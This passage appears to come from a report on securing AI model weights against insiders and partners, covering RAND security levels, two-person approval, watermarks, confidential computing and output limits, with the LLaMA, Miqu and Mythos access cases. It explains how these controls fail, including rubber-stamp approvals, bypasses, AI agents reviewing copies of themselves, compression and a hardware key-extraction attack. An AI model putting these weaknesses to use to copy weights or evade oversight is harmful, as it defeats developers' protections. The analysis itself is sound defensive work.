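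Recruiters cause a different problem because they can choose whom to approach. RAND notes that attempts to recruit insiders often begin with a search for people with access who are vulnerable or influential. A recruiter who needs only one accomplice will look for the employee who is in debt or furious with a manager, so the average employee's p matters much less than the p of the most persuadable person on the list. A list of 1,000 is more likely to include somebody very persuadable than a list of 20, so cutting still helps, but we can no longer use the formula to calculate by how much. If a company removed 80 out of 100 people at random, the easiest target would have a one-in-five chance of still being there, and even if that person was gone, the recruiter could try the next easiest.

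Recruiters also have reason to spend more effort on each person when fewer people have access, so p may rise as N falls. RAND's recommendations for SL5 add personal protection for people who handle sensitive material, which would be hard to afford for a thousand employees.

### How small the group should be

RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how many people may have each of three kinds of access to model weights. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, in a room where no one may bring in or take out storage devices. Up to 20 may make copies of the weights, but several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve the copying each time and agree on the number of copies in advance.

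The benchmark does not specify whether the groups may overlap, so the total could be anywhere from 100 to 170 people. With the illustrative p, the yearly risk is 1% to 1.7%, although p should be lower for people who can take data out only slowly. SL3 also sets no limit on how many people may edit the guarding code, because RAND relies on approval by a second person instead. A company could meet all three limits and still list several hundred people in its inventory.

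RAND offers its benchmarks as rough calibration, so the difference between 50 people and 60 means little. The experts it consulted disagreed sharply about the number. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company aggressively reduces the number of authorised people, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The three limits fall between these positions, since the limit of 20 people who can copy the weights is in the low tens but the limit of 100 who can run code is above that range.

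Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as access. RAND thinks restricted interfaces, software that lets people use the weights without reading them, can remove much of the conflict between security and productivity. If such an interface works, the 100 people who use it add little risk, and an expert who wants a limit in the low tens could accept them. But if a skilled engineer can get around it, all 100 should be counted with the people who can copy the weights.

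The remaining disagreement is about whether the lower risk justifies the lost work. If p is 1 in 10,000, cutting access from 100 people to 20 lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.2%, and a company might reasonably decide that the work of the other 80 is worth more than that. If p is 1 in 1,000, the same cut lowers the risk from 9.5% to 2%, and keeping the longer list is much harder to defend. The case for a very short list also gets stronger as models become more dangerous, because a leak would be expected to do more harm.

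### Two-person approval

Some people need a dangerous access right but don't need to use it alone. Under two-person approval, also called multiparty authorisation, nobody can carry out a sensitive action without a colleague's agreement. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applies this rule to its weights. An employee who needs access first proves their identity with a physical security key, which a hacker can't steal by email. They give a reason for the request, and a second person has to authorise it at the time. The system then grants access for a limited period and ends it automatically. RAND also asks that at least two people approve changes to security-sensitive code.

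In theory, this is very effective. With 100 people and the illustrative p, the chance that at least one of them tries to leak the weights in a given year is 1%, but the chance that two or more do is only about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. But an insider doesn't need a willing accomplice if the approver isn't paying attention. If the approver accepts one request in five without checking it, the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.2%. That is the same reduction as cutting the list from 100 people to 20, without anyone losing access, but the risk is still 40 times what it would be if a leak required two people to independently decide to leak.

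The 0.2% also holds only if the insider tries once. Someone who submits five requests, each with a one-in-five chance of being approved, has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval. Refused requests should therefore go to the security team, and the person who makes a request shouldn't choose who approves it.

Approvers have little reason to stay alert. At the illustrative p, someone who reviewed every request from 100 colleagues would wait a century, on average, for the first malicious one. Anthropic has found a similar problem with its coding agent, Claude Code, which usually shows the user a command before running it. These reviews appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because reviewers rarely find anything malicious. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking. People probably take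 a request for the weights more seriously than a routine coding command, so one in five may be too pessimistic. A company could test this by sending its approvers fake requests they should refuse and counting how many they approve.

Bypasses are a second weakness. RAND calls it critical that nobody can get around the rule, whether by using a feature that forces a change through, opening files outside the normal tools or exploiting an existing flaw. Companies have a legitimate reason to build bypasses, because an engineer repairing a broken service at night may be the only one awake. An alarm and a review the next day can help deter a thief from using a bypass, but they can't undo the copying of a file. In its 2025 account of its protections, Anthropic said it still had to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

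The rule also fails if one person controls both accounts, because a computer cannot directly verify that two accounts belong to two people acting separately. An administrator who can reset a colleague's login could make a request and then approve it. An intruder who has taken over two employees' laptops could do the same overnight. RAND's SL4 benchmark therefore adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the code of the weight interface takes effect, so that other people can notice and block it. Colleagues may also lend each other their credentials as a favour, much as someone allegedly swiped Ding's badge for him at Google.

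AI agents make this failure more likely. If an agent writes a change under one employee's account and a copy of the same model reviews it under another's, both copies have the same weaknesses. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. For code that protects the weights, Anthropic would lose much of the benefit of a second opinion unless a person, or at least a different model, also read the change.

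Anthropic does not claim that two-person approval protects it against the employees who use that process. Its AI Safety Level 3, an internal standard unrelated to RAND's SL3, covers "basic insiders", who are employees without access to the systems that process the weights. Anyone who has lasting access or can request temporary access counts as a "sophisticated insider", whatever their skill, and the standard excludes them. It still excluded them in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet achieved. A board or regulator therefore has good reason to ask how many people have access or can request it, because that is also the number of employees against whom Anthropic does not claim to be secure.

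### What the cuts cost researchers

Almost everyone who loses access under these measures meant no harm, and some can no longer work the way they did. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, even authorised users may not read the weights directly, which rules out the usual debugging and interpretability tools. Researchers must either rebuild these tools to run beside the weights and return only limited results, or work on the isolated network. RAND considers the isolated network promising for the most flexible work, but more expensive and harder to expand. Researchers there can't look things up online or download missing software on the same machine, and at most 50 people may use the room.

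RAND accepts that the security review it wants for sensitive actions may cause significant delay. Under the 24-hour rule at SL4, a researcher who needs ten changes to the interface code, each depending on the result of the one before, will wait at least ten days. SL5 puts security so far ahead of keeping the service running that engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

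Restricting access also slows some work meant to make models safer. Interpretability researchers may be looking for a hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and a company that keeps them away from the weights reduces the risk of theft but raises the risk of missing that behaviour. This is a serious objection to giving very few people access, but a weaker one to stopping people from copying the weights. A researcher can develop a tool on a small model or on one whose weights are already public, such as Kimi K3, and use the guarded model only for the final experiments. The company can also give safety researchers priority in the isolated room.

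There is little evidence on how much productivity a company would lose. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture, and gave very different estimates of their drawbacks and benefits. Some measures seem to reduce productivity only slightly. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its stricter rules for changing sensitive code had not significantly slowed its engineers, though it has an interest in saying so.

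Isolating networks is likely to reduce productivity more. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. It then built prototype environments and ran its own workloads in them to test how much productivity it would lose. In its October update, the company gave no figure for that loss but said it plans to move inference systems, which run finished models, into isolated environments in the near future. These systems repeat the same few operations, so they can be restricted far more tightly than exploratory research, and their operators are probably the easiest people to remove from the list of those with access.

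## Giving clients, contractors and cloud providers access

A single contract can undo months of work by a developer to reduce the number of people with access to its model weights. Suppose the developer installs a model at a client where 300 engineers and administrators have rights on the relevant servers. Any of them could now play a part in a leak, although the developer never interviewed them, does not know when they change jobs and may never learn their names. If 100 of the developer's own staff already had access, the yearly risk of a leak rises from 1% to about 4% on the last section's illustrative figures.

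Permission to use a model spreads in the same way, even if the weights stay where they are. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to a small group of launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, thought this probably meant thousands of people had access. By June, the preview had reached roughly 200 organisations, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

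### What a client stands to lose

If the weights leak, the developer loses much of the value of its training run and part of its lead over rivals. The public bears the harm from anyone who runs the model without safeguards. The client may lose the contract and some of its reputation, but it still has a working model. A client that considers only its own losses will therefore spend less on protecting the weights than the developer would like, even if it means the developer no harm.

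The client's engineers also want to open the model with familiar tools, try it on a spare server and pass it to a colleague in another office. Each shortcut saves the client time but puts most of the added risk on the developer. A contractor that tests unreleased models may work for several rival developers at once, and its short-term staff may have little reason to care about any of them.

Developers add to the risk when they rush to win customers. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the company had retrained an existing model to start working quickly with a few selected customers. An employee of one of those customers leaked the model. RAND also warns that someone can invest in a developer in order to promote a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access, without the developer realising that this was the aim.

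Some clients protect secrets better than the developer does. A large bank or an intelligence agency may have a bigger and more experienced security team than a young AI company. A client that gets an advantage from a model would also prefer its competitors not to have it for free. The developer therefore has to judge each client separately.

### Four forms of access

The table lists the main forms of access from the least exposed to the most.

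| Form of access | Who can copy the weights | What the developer can still see | Why a client may want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through the developer's service | Some of the developer's staff, and possibly its hosting company's | Accounts, volume of use and usually the requests | No hardware to buy or maintain |
| Model hosted by a cloud provider | The same people, and possibly the cloud provider's staff | Often only the volume of use | Its data already sits with that provider |
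| Weights on the client's own machines | The client's administrators, and anyone they let in | Little, or nothing if the machines are offline | Secrecy, privacy and protection from a sudden shutdown |
| Weights handed over for research | Every recipient | Only what the recipients report or publish | Freedom to inspect and alter the model |

A client that uses the developer's service never holds the weights, so the developer can cut off one client or all of them. Both happened in June 2026. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, was among about 150 organisations that joined Glasswing early that month, but it soon lost its access, according to *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* (James, 2026). Days later, the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos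 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

The same power gives clients a good reason to want their own copy. A company that runs a power grid might reasonably refuse to depend on a model that a foreign government can withdraw overnight. The shutdown frustrated customers in the cybersecurity and technology industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days (김, *미국 정부 앤트로픽 클로드 수출 통제 해제*, 2026). Constantin reported that in the meantime some early users, including Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos, kept access to the older preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency was among those without access.

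Privacy is another reason a client may want its own copy of the weights. A developer wants to read requests to catch misuse, but a law firm or a hospital may have a duty to keep the same text confidential. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a system that tries to satisfy both (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). It combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, which means the developer does not store the client's requests and answers. A client that accepts this has less need for its own copy, although it still has to trust the developer to keep its promise.

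Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to models that other companies have trained. The client still can't copy the weights, but some of the provider's administrators and technicians might be able to, because the provider runs the machines that hold them. It is disputed whether Anthropic's security policy counts such staff as insiders. The developer may see less of the client's activity than it would on its own service, because requests can stay within the client's account at the provider. A client that already keeps its records with the provider then has one fewer company to trust.

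RAND considers cloud storage acceptable at the lower security levels. A standard cloud data centre meets its SL2 rule on guards and entry, and small companies gain many protections by using one. At SL3, however, the weights must be on machines that the provider doesn't share among customers, and no third-party service may have access to them. Any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer. At SL4, the hardware needs at least a separate room, and RAND suspects that no standard cloud service could meet the requirements, though a more specialised one might.

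A cloud provider also has its own interests. Amazon invests in Anthropic, hosts its models and develops competing ones. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person close to the White House who said that, just before the June shutdown, Amazon told the US government about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. If the account is right, Amazon may well have acted responsibly, but a developer can't assume that its host will always put the developer's interests first.

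If the weights are on a client's own machines, anyone who administers those machines may be able to copy them. If the machines are offline, the developer can't see what happens to the weights after installation. Some clients have no real alternative. An intelligence agency can't send classified documents to a company's servers, and a ship at sea may not have a reliable connection. RAND's SL4 benchmark never allows third parties access to the weights, so a developer that wanted to reach SL4 could supply such a client only if the hardware prevented the client from reading them.

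Researchers want weights for work that a service usually does not allow, such as examining the calculations inside the model, retraining it, or repeating an experiment on a version that will not change. A sealed machine could be enough for a client that only runs the model, but not for a researcher who needs to examine or change its internals, so research access exposes the weights most.

### LLaMA, 2023

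In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. OpenAI and Google offered their best models only through their own services, but Meta let approved outsiders download the files. According to VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta decided case by case whether to give access to academics, industrial researchers and people from government and civil society, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use.

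On Friday 3 March, about a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link led to a torrent, which lets everyone who downloads a file share pieces of it with others, so there is no central copy to remove. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that a user also proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's public code page. Analytics India Magazine interpreted this as mocking the application process. At 16 bits per weight, the largest of the four models takes up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

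Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told VICE that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but that Meta still believed its strategy balanced responsibility and openness. The company sent takedown requests and one copy on GitHub went offline, but this did not affect the torrents. It is not publicly known whether the leaker was an approved researcher or got the file from one.

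In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop the weights from spreading. They also asked whether it had considered offering access through a service or a restricted environment on its own machines. The senators thought Meta should have known that the model would spread. That seems fair, since any one recipient could spread it by passing on the whole file.

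The senators recognised that sharing weights allows kinds of research and testing that closed systems make difficult. But Meta's compromise did not achieve what Meta intended. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. That July, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

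### Miqu, 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most of the tests users ran, and on one test only OpenAI's GPT-4 did better.

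Users soon suspected where it came from. According to its page, the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, the layout that separates a user's text from the model's replies. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", VentureBeat reported. Quantised copies are smaller, so easier to move and run. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Some people thought Mistral itself had leaked the model, because it often released new models without announcement.

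Within days, Mensch confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had trained the model from Llama 2 and, he said, had distributed it "quite openly". He did not name the customer or say what had happened to the employee.

Mistral's response was mild. Mensch suggested on the leaked model's page that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not ask for the model's removal. The replies on Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution* are mostly jokes and congratulations, and one user asked him to release the full version now that the copy was out. Another user was furious and called it a stolen early-access model that Mistral might have had good reasons to hold back. By then, people had converted the weights back to a 16-bit format several times, which does not restore the lost precision but makes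 the model easier to retrain.

Mistral could be relaxed about the Miqu leak because it had newer models and a reputation for openness. A company whose best model had leaked, or whose model could help people build weapons, would have had just as little chance of getting the copies back. In 2024, RAND counted two leaks, LLaMA and Miqu, and both times the developer had knowingly given the weights to outsiders.

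### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

In the Mythos case, unlike these two, unauthorised people used the model but nobody reported any loss of weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article describes only this use, although its headline contains the word "leaked".

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a small group in a private online forum got access to the model. They used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. They guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models, helped by details from a data breach at another supplier, Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to help train AI models.

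The group kept using Mythos and proved it to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Its members said they avoided cybersecurity tasks, reportedly so that Anthropic would not notice them. They were "building simple websites", according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. A member also claimed that they could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. The harm seems to have been small, but only because of how the group chose to use the model.

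When Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. According to VKTR, Anthropic had not yet confirmed how the group got in, whether it had revoked their access or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities.

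Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. AI Pulse's *White House Suspected of China Link in Anthropic AI Export Restrictions* (2026), a short summary of an article in The Verge, says the access ended after two weeks, which is about when Bloomberg published its story. That timing would fit Anthropic having learned of the problem from a journalist, but it is weak evidence.

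In June, a person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House had restricted Mythos partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access. The source did not identify the group or explain how it might have got in. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the restrictions. Other reports pointed to a South Korean phone company among Anthropic's new partners, and SK Telecom denied any link with China (서 (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 韓 통신사 의혹…통신3사 "연관 없다*). No public evidence confirms or rules out Chinese access, and none of these reports describes a theft of weights.

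### Reviewing partners and writing contracts

Before sharing anything, a developer can check how a partner stores secrets, who administers its systems and who owns it. From SL2 upwards, RAND expects the security team to review every new vendor. A review would probably have helped most in the Mythos case, if it had tested what a contractor's login could open. The login apparently opened a model that the public had only just heard of, if the user knew its address. People can guess an address, so access should depend on the permissions given to each login.

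A review of Mistral's customer might have revealed that an ordinary employee could copy the weights. Mistral could then have insisted on tighter storage or kept the model on its own servers. Meta did review its applicants, but apparently by asking who they were and what they wanted to study. Checking how each applicant would store the weights would have been slow and would not have stopped an approved researcher who wanted to share them. Meta would have done better to give fewer people the weights and let the others use the model on Meta's servers.

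A partner that passes a review can still make mistakes later. For example, an outside firm's setup mistake left Claude models connected to the internet. Anthropic first reported three incidents, then described a fourth from the same firm's tests in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The fourth dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Repeated checks during a contract are expensive for both sides, so a developer has to reserve them for the partners that could do the most damage.

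A developer can also require a separate account for each named user instead of a shared company login. This alone would not have kept the group out of Mythos, since the credentials they used belonged to a particular person. It would have worked better combined with a physical security key, which is harder to share online than a password, and with permissions limited to the models that person was evaluating. Anthropic could then also have looked for one account active in several places at once. For Miqu, a short list of named users would have meant fewer possible leakers and made the leaker easier to find. For LLaMA it would have changed little, because Meta already knew whom it had approved and lost control of the file as soon as they downloaded it.

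A contract can make the client bear more of the cost of a leak. It can limit who may use the model, give the developer a right to inspect, require the client to report an incident within a day, and set a penalty. The penalty gives the client's managers a reason to spend on security, but few clients could repay the cost of training a leading model, and the money would not go to people harmed by a criminal using the model. A penalty on the company also does little to deter an enthusiastic employee who has never read the contract.

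LLaMA's licence did not prevent the leak, and it could not bind an anonymous stranger who downloaded the torrent. Mistral has not published the terms of its early-access contracts, so it is hard to say whether stricter terms would have made the customer more careful. In the Mythos case, a duty to report shared credentials would have helped only if the contractor had noticed the sharing. The group had reason to hide it, so the contractor might not have noticed before Anthropic did.

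Developers should also close accounts promptly when a project ends or someone leaves, since nobody may be watching an unused account. This is easy and sensible, but it would probably not have changed any of the three cases. The person behind the Mythos access still worked for the contractor, The Next Web reported. The LLaMA and Miqu leakers already had the files. Closing an account does not remove a client's copy. The developer can only ask the client to delete it, and has no reliable way to check that no other copy remains.

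### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden mark that helps show whose copy of a model has leaked. The developer gives each client a slightly different copy and records the differences. For example, the developer can nudge a secret selection of weights up or down by amounts too small to noticeably affect the model's answers. Up can stand for 1 and down for 0, so eight bits give 256 labels, enough for all the organisations that had the Mythos preview in June. When a copy leaks, the developer compares it with the original to read the label.

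Quantising the model, which rounds its weights, can damage such a mark, so the developer repeats each bit many times. Suppose it writes each bit into 1,001 weights, and quantising flips 40% of them at random. About 600 will still be correct, so a majority vote will almost certainly recover the bit. This calculation assumes random errors, but someone trying to remove the mark could retrain the model, or compare their copy with another client's and alter the weights that differ.

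The developer can also train each copy to give a particular odd reply to a secret question. The developer can then test a suspicious online service by asking the question, without having the file. But retraining might remove this mark as well, and a user might ask the question by accident.

On the Hugging Face page, a user asked whether the leaker had avoided Miqu's watermark by quantising the model. Another replied that the version Mistral shared with its partners was already quantised. Mensch did not explain how the mark worked, whether each customer had a different one, or whether it had led Mistral to the customer. If every customer got the same mark, it could prove only that the model was Mistral's. Separate marks could have identified the customer, but Mistral would also have needed the customer's logs or a different copy for each person to identify the employee.

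LLaMA's files may have contained something similar. According to an unconfirmed report in Analytics India Magazine, the leaker left in an identifier that Meta had added to trace leaks, but Meta took no visible action in the days that followed. Even if the report is right, the identifier did not stop the leak or slow the file's spread. A mark in the weights would have been useless for Mythos, because the group never had the weights.

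A watermark may, at most, deter someone who knows about it and expects the developer to act. It shows only whose copy leaked. If an intruder steals a careful client's copy, the watermark identifies the client, so a developer that treats it as proof of guilt could punish the victim.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to let a client run a model on its own machine without being able to read the weights. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read.

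To install a model this way, the developer first writes a small program that only runs the model, and has independent experts audit it. The client's machine loads the program into the protected area. The hardware then computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key the manufacturer built into the chip. It also creates a new encryption key that never leaves the protected area. The developer checks the signature and the fingerprint, and only then sends the weights, encrypted so that only the new key can unlock them. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area, answers the client's requests and lets only the answers out. An employee who copies the file from the disk gets only encrypted data.

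This suits clients with good reasons for wanting their own copy, because their requests can stay on their premises. However, the developer can't see misuse unless the audited program monitors for it. The developer could also make the program stop whenever its permission expires, which would restore some of the control it has over its own service. But a client that wanted a model nobody could switch off would have reason to refuse.

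The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND judged the versions for AI chips not yet ready for production. RAND also set conditions that an ordinary installation might not meet. The protected area must run only audited code, the code must have no way to output the weights or their key, and the hardware must resist physical attacks, which AI chips at the time did not.

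Cloud companies have since begun to rent out AI chips with this feature, but it is still vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys using a device costing less than $1,000, attached between a server's processor and its memory. With these keys they could fake the proof that an Nvidia chip was running in protected mode. A client that keeps the machine in its own building has the time and privacy to carry out such an attack. Confidential computing is therefore weakest against a determined client with skilled engineers, and much stronger against an employee who can log in to the server but can't open it up unnoticed.

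The employee who leaked Mistral's Miqu model in January 2024 seems to have been of the second kind. The technology would probably have prevented that leak if it had been ready, since nothing suggests that the employee would have taken a server apart. Some of LLaMA's users only wanted to run the model and could have used a sealed copy, but Meta was sharing it so that researchers could study and improve it, and many of them needed the weights themselves. The technology would not have affected the group that used Mythos, because they sent requests through a contractor's login and got answers, as the contractor's own staff did.

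## Limiting what an authorised person can copy

The group that used Mythos without permission had no weights to pass on. A developer can put many of its own staff in a similar position by having researchers run, test and retrain models through a restricted interface that never gives them the weights file. A researcher who turns against the company, or is deceived by a recruiter, then has much less to give away. The company still has to trust the people who build and maintain the interface.

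Some organisations already protect cryptographic keys this way. They keep a key in a hardware security module, a sealed device that uses the key on request, for example to sign a document, without ever releasing it. The authorities that vouch for the identity of websites keep their master keys in such devices. RAND recommends developing a version for AI that could run and retrain a model but could not output its weights, and thinks this would be far more robust than its other proposals. It would be harder to build than a device for keys, which are tiny and do one job, because a model can take up terabytes and researchers keep thinking of new things to do with it.

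For SL3, RAND proposes three designs that need less new technology. Depending on the design, people can use the weights only through a short list of reviewed functions, run any code they like with a limit on output, or use the weights freely in an isolated room. A company can choose different designs for different copies of the weights, but every copy must have at least one.

### Functions that never return the weights

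In the first design, people can reach the model only through software functions that the security team has reviewed, each of which takes one kind of input and returns one kind of output. A public service may need only one function, which takes in text and returns the model's next token.

Retraining needs more access because training software runs an example through the model, measures how far the result is from the desired one, and works backwards through the layers to find out what to change. RAND suggests splitting this between two functions. The first takes the numbers that represent a piece of text and returns the results from the model's last layer. The second takes the researcher's correction to those results and returns the matching correction to the input. Researchers can then use their own code to define what counts as a better answer, while the weights stay on the server. RAND recommends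 giving only trusted researchers access to these functions.

This design suits repetitive work, such as serving customers, running standard tests or retraining a model on new examples, but it is a poor fit for exploratory research. A researcher with an unusual idea has to ask for a new function, wait for an engineer to write it and then wait for the security team to review it. The code also has to be simple and use very little outside software, which makes it expensive to write. RAND thinks that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the strict software review it wants at SL4, because they depend on so many other packages. The company would have to work hard to secure them or build its own.

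A function can still leak the weights a little at a time. In RAND's simplest example, a function returns a single weight, and someone can keep calling it until they have the whole model. Other leaks are harder to spot. If a function lets researchers choose their own formula for scoring the model's errors, it can give the weights away even though it returns only the score. The reviewer therefore has to work out what a very large number of calls would reveal, and repeat this for every function that a new project adds.

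Staff may also want a version of the service without the usual limits, for convenience or testing. RAND rules this out for sufficiently capable models, since everyone would then use the unlimited version for anything difficult. At SL4, it calls for all requests to pass through special hardware that offers only a few simple operations and cannot run other programs. An intruder who got into the company's network could then send requests but not add new functions.

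### Free use of code behind an output limit

The second design lets researchers run any code on the weights but allows very little data to leave. RAND describes a server with two connections, one that only takes in code and data, and a slow one that only sends out results. Nobody has to understand what the code does. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. This holds for both an employee nobody suspects and a hacker who exploits an unknown flaw.

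An output limit suits exploratory research because the findings are usually much smaller than the data behind them. An interpretability researcher might examine billions of values inside the model to produce one chart. RAND also points out that a person cannot read more than about 100 bits per second, so a slow connection should be enough for researchers if the software uses it efficiently.

Many researchers would have to change how they work, though. Suppose a model represents each token, at each layer, by 10,000 numbers of two bytes each. A record of one layer then takes 20 KB per token, so an allowance of 1 GB covers 50,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. Researchers who usually download such records to study on another machine would have to do the whole analysis on the server. Someone who left a debugging tool running could use up a month's allowance by accident, and RAND expects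 that companies will have to develop software to prevent this.

The argument from reading speed is weaker now that AI agents do some of the research, because an agent can read far more than 100 bits per second. A company that runs its agents outside the protected area will be tempted to raise the limit for them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), guidance for organisations seeking the highest security level, recommends putting systems that need a lot of data inside the protected area, which it calls a Weight Enclave. An agent there can read any amount of data, and only its finished results count towards the limit.

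### How long a copy would take

How well an output limit works depends on the size of the model. A model that fills 1 TB (1,000 GB) at 16 bits per weight still performs decently when quantised to 4 bits, so a thief would need to copy only 250 GB. Part of a model may also be dangerous, because many models consist of partly separate sections called experts. RAND thinks that a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size, or 100 GB in this example, and preferably less. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights can be compressed further than standard practice suggested, so any limit needs a wide margin.

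RAND gives two examples of a limit. One caps everything that leaves the server each year at 1% of the size of the weights, which is 10 GB for this model. The other allows each approved researcher 1 GB a month, with no more than 50 accounts. The table shows how long it would take to take out a full copy of the weights under each limit.

| Size of the copy | Total limit of 10 GB a year | One account with 1 GB a month | 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each, all misused |
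|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, the full model | 100 years | 83 years | 20 months |
| 250 GB, at 4 bits per weight | 25 years | 21 years | 5 months |
| 100 GB, the size RAND advises assuming | 10 years | 8 years | 2 months |

The personal allowance seems strict if only one person misuses it, but 50 accounts can together send out 600 GB a year, which is 60 times the total limit. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder or administrator who controls all the accounts could do this alone. SL3 also allows up to 100 people this kind of access, and using 100 accounts would halve the times in the last column. A personal quota therefore needs a limit on the total as well.

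The total limit is much harder on researchers. If 50 people share 10 GB a year equally, each gets about 17 MB a month, which is plenty for text and simple charts but little else. A shared pool would help, since someone who needs 500 MB for one project could use other people's unused allowance. The company could also raise the total to 50 GB a year, and a 100 GB copy would still take two years.

RAND's figures are illustrations and do not fit together as one design. It mentions a server that sends out at most 400 KB an hour, which is about 890 bits per second, or nine times its estimate of how fast one person can read. Over a month this comes to roughly 290 MB for all the server's users combined, less than a third of the 1 GB that RAND would allow a single researcher. A company would do better to decide how much of its model it can tolerate leaking in a year, and work out the allowances from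 that.

Whether ten years is long enough depends on why someone wants the model. A rival firm has little use for a ten-year-old model. A model that could help someone build a weapon may still be dangerous at that age, although by then a model that anyone can download might give the same help. A slow leak also gives the security team more time to notice it, whereas they would have only weeks if copying the model out took two months.

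An output limit works only for large models. For a 10 GB model, a limit of 1% of its size a year would give 50 researchers 2 MB each, while a limit of 10 GB a year would let the whole model out. RAND accepts that limiting output may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* likewise assumes that the model is much larger than the results that have to leave, and calls for other controls where it isn't. A company that sells a small version of its best model should therefore check separately whether an output limit is workable for that version.

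The limit also has to apply to every route out. At SL3, RAND requires it only for people who use this second design. At SL4, it covers all network connections between the protected machines and the outside world, and the company enforces it in hardware, for example with cables that cannot carry more data than the limit allows. Hardware is harder to tamper with because an administrator would have to enter a guarded room to replace a cable, but could change a software setting from a desk.

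The company still sometimes has to move the whole file, for example to set up a new data centre. At 10 GB a year that would take a century, so the limit needs an exception, which a thief would have good reason to target. RAND proposes having several people approve each copy, but the protection this gives depends on how carefully they check.

### An isolated room

The third design lets engineers open the weights with their usual tools and extract as much as they like inside a secured room, but stops them from taking anything out. They work on a computer or network with no outside connection and with USB ports and Bluetooth switched off. Guards check that nobody brings a storage device into the room or removes one.

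This design suits work in which researchers can't predict what they will need to look at, such as finding out why a model behaves strangely, though they can't do that work from home. It costs more than the other designs because the room needs its own computing power as well as guards. A model the size of Kimi K3 takes more than one server to run, all of which have to be isolated, and the company can't use their chips for its customers.

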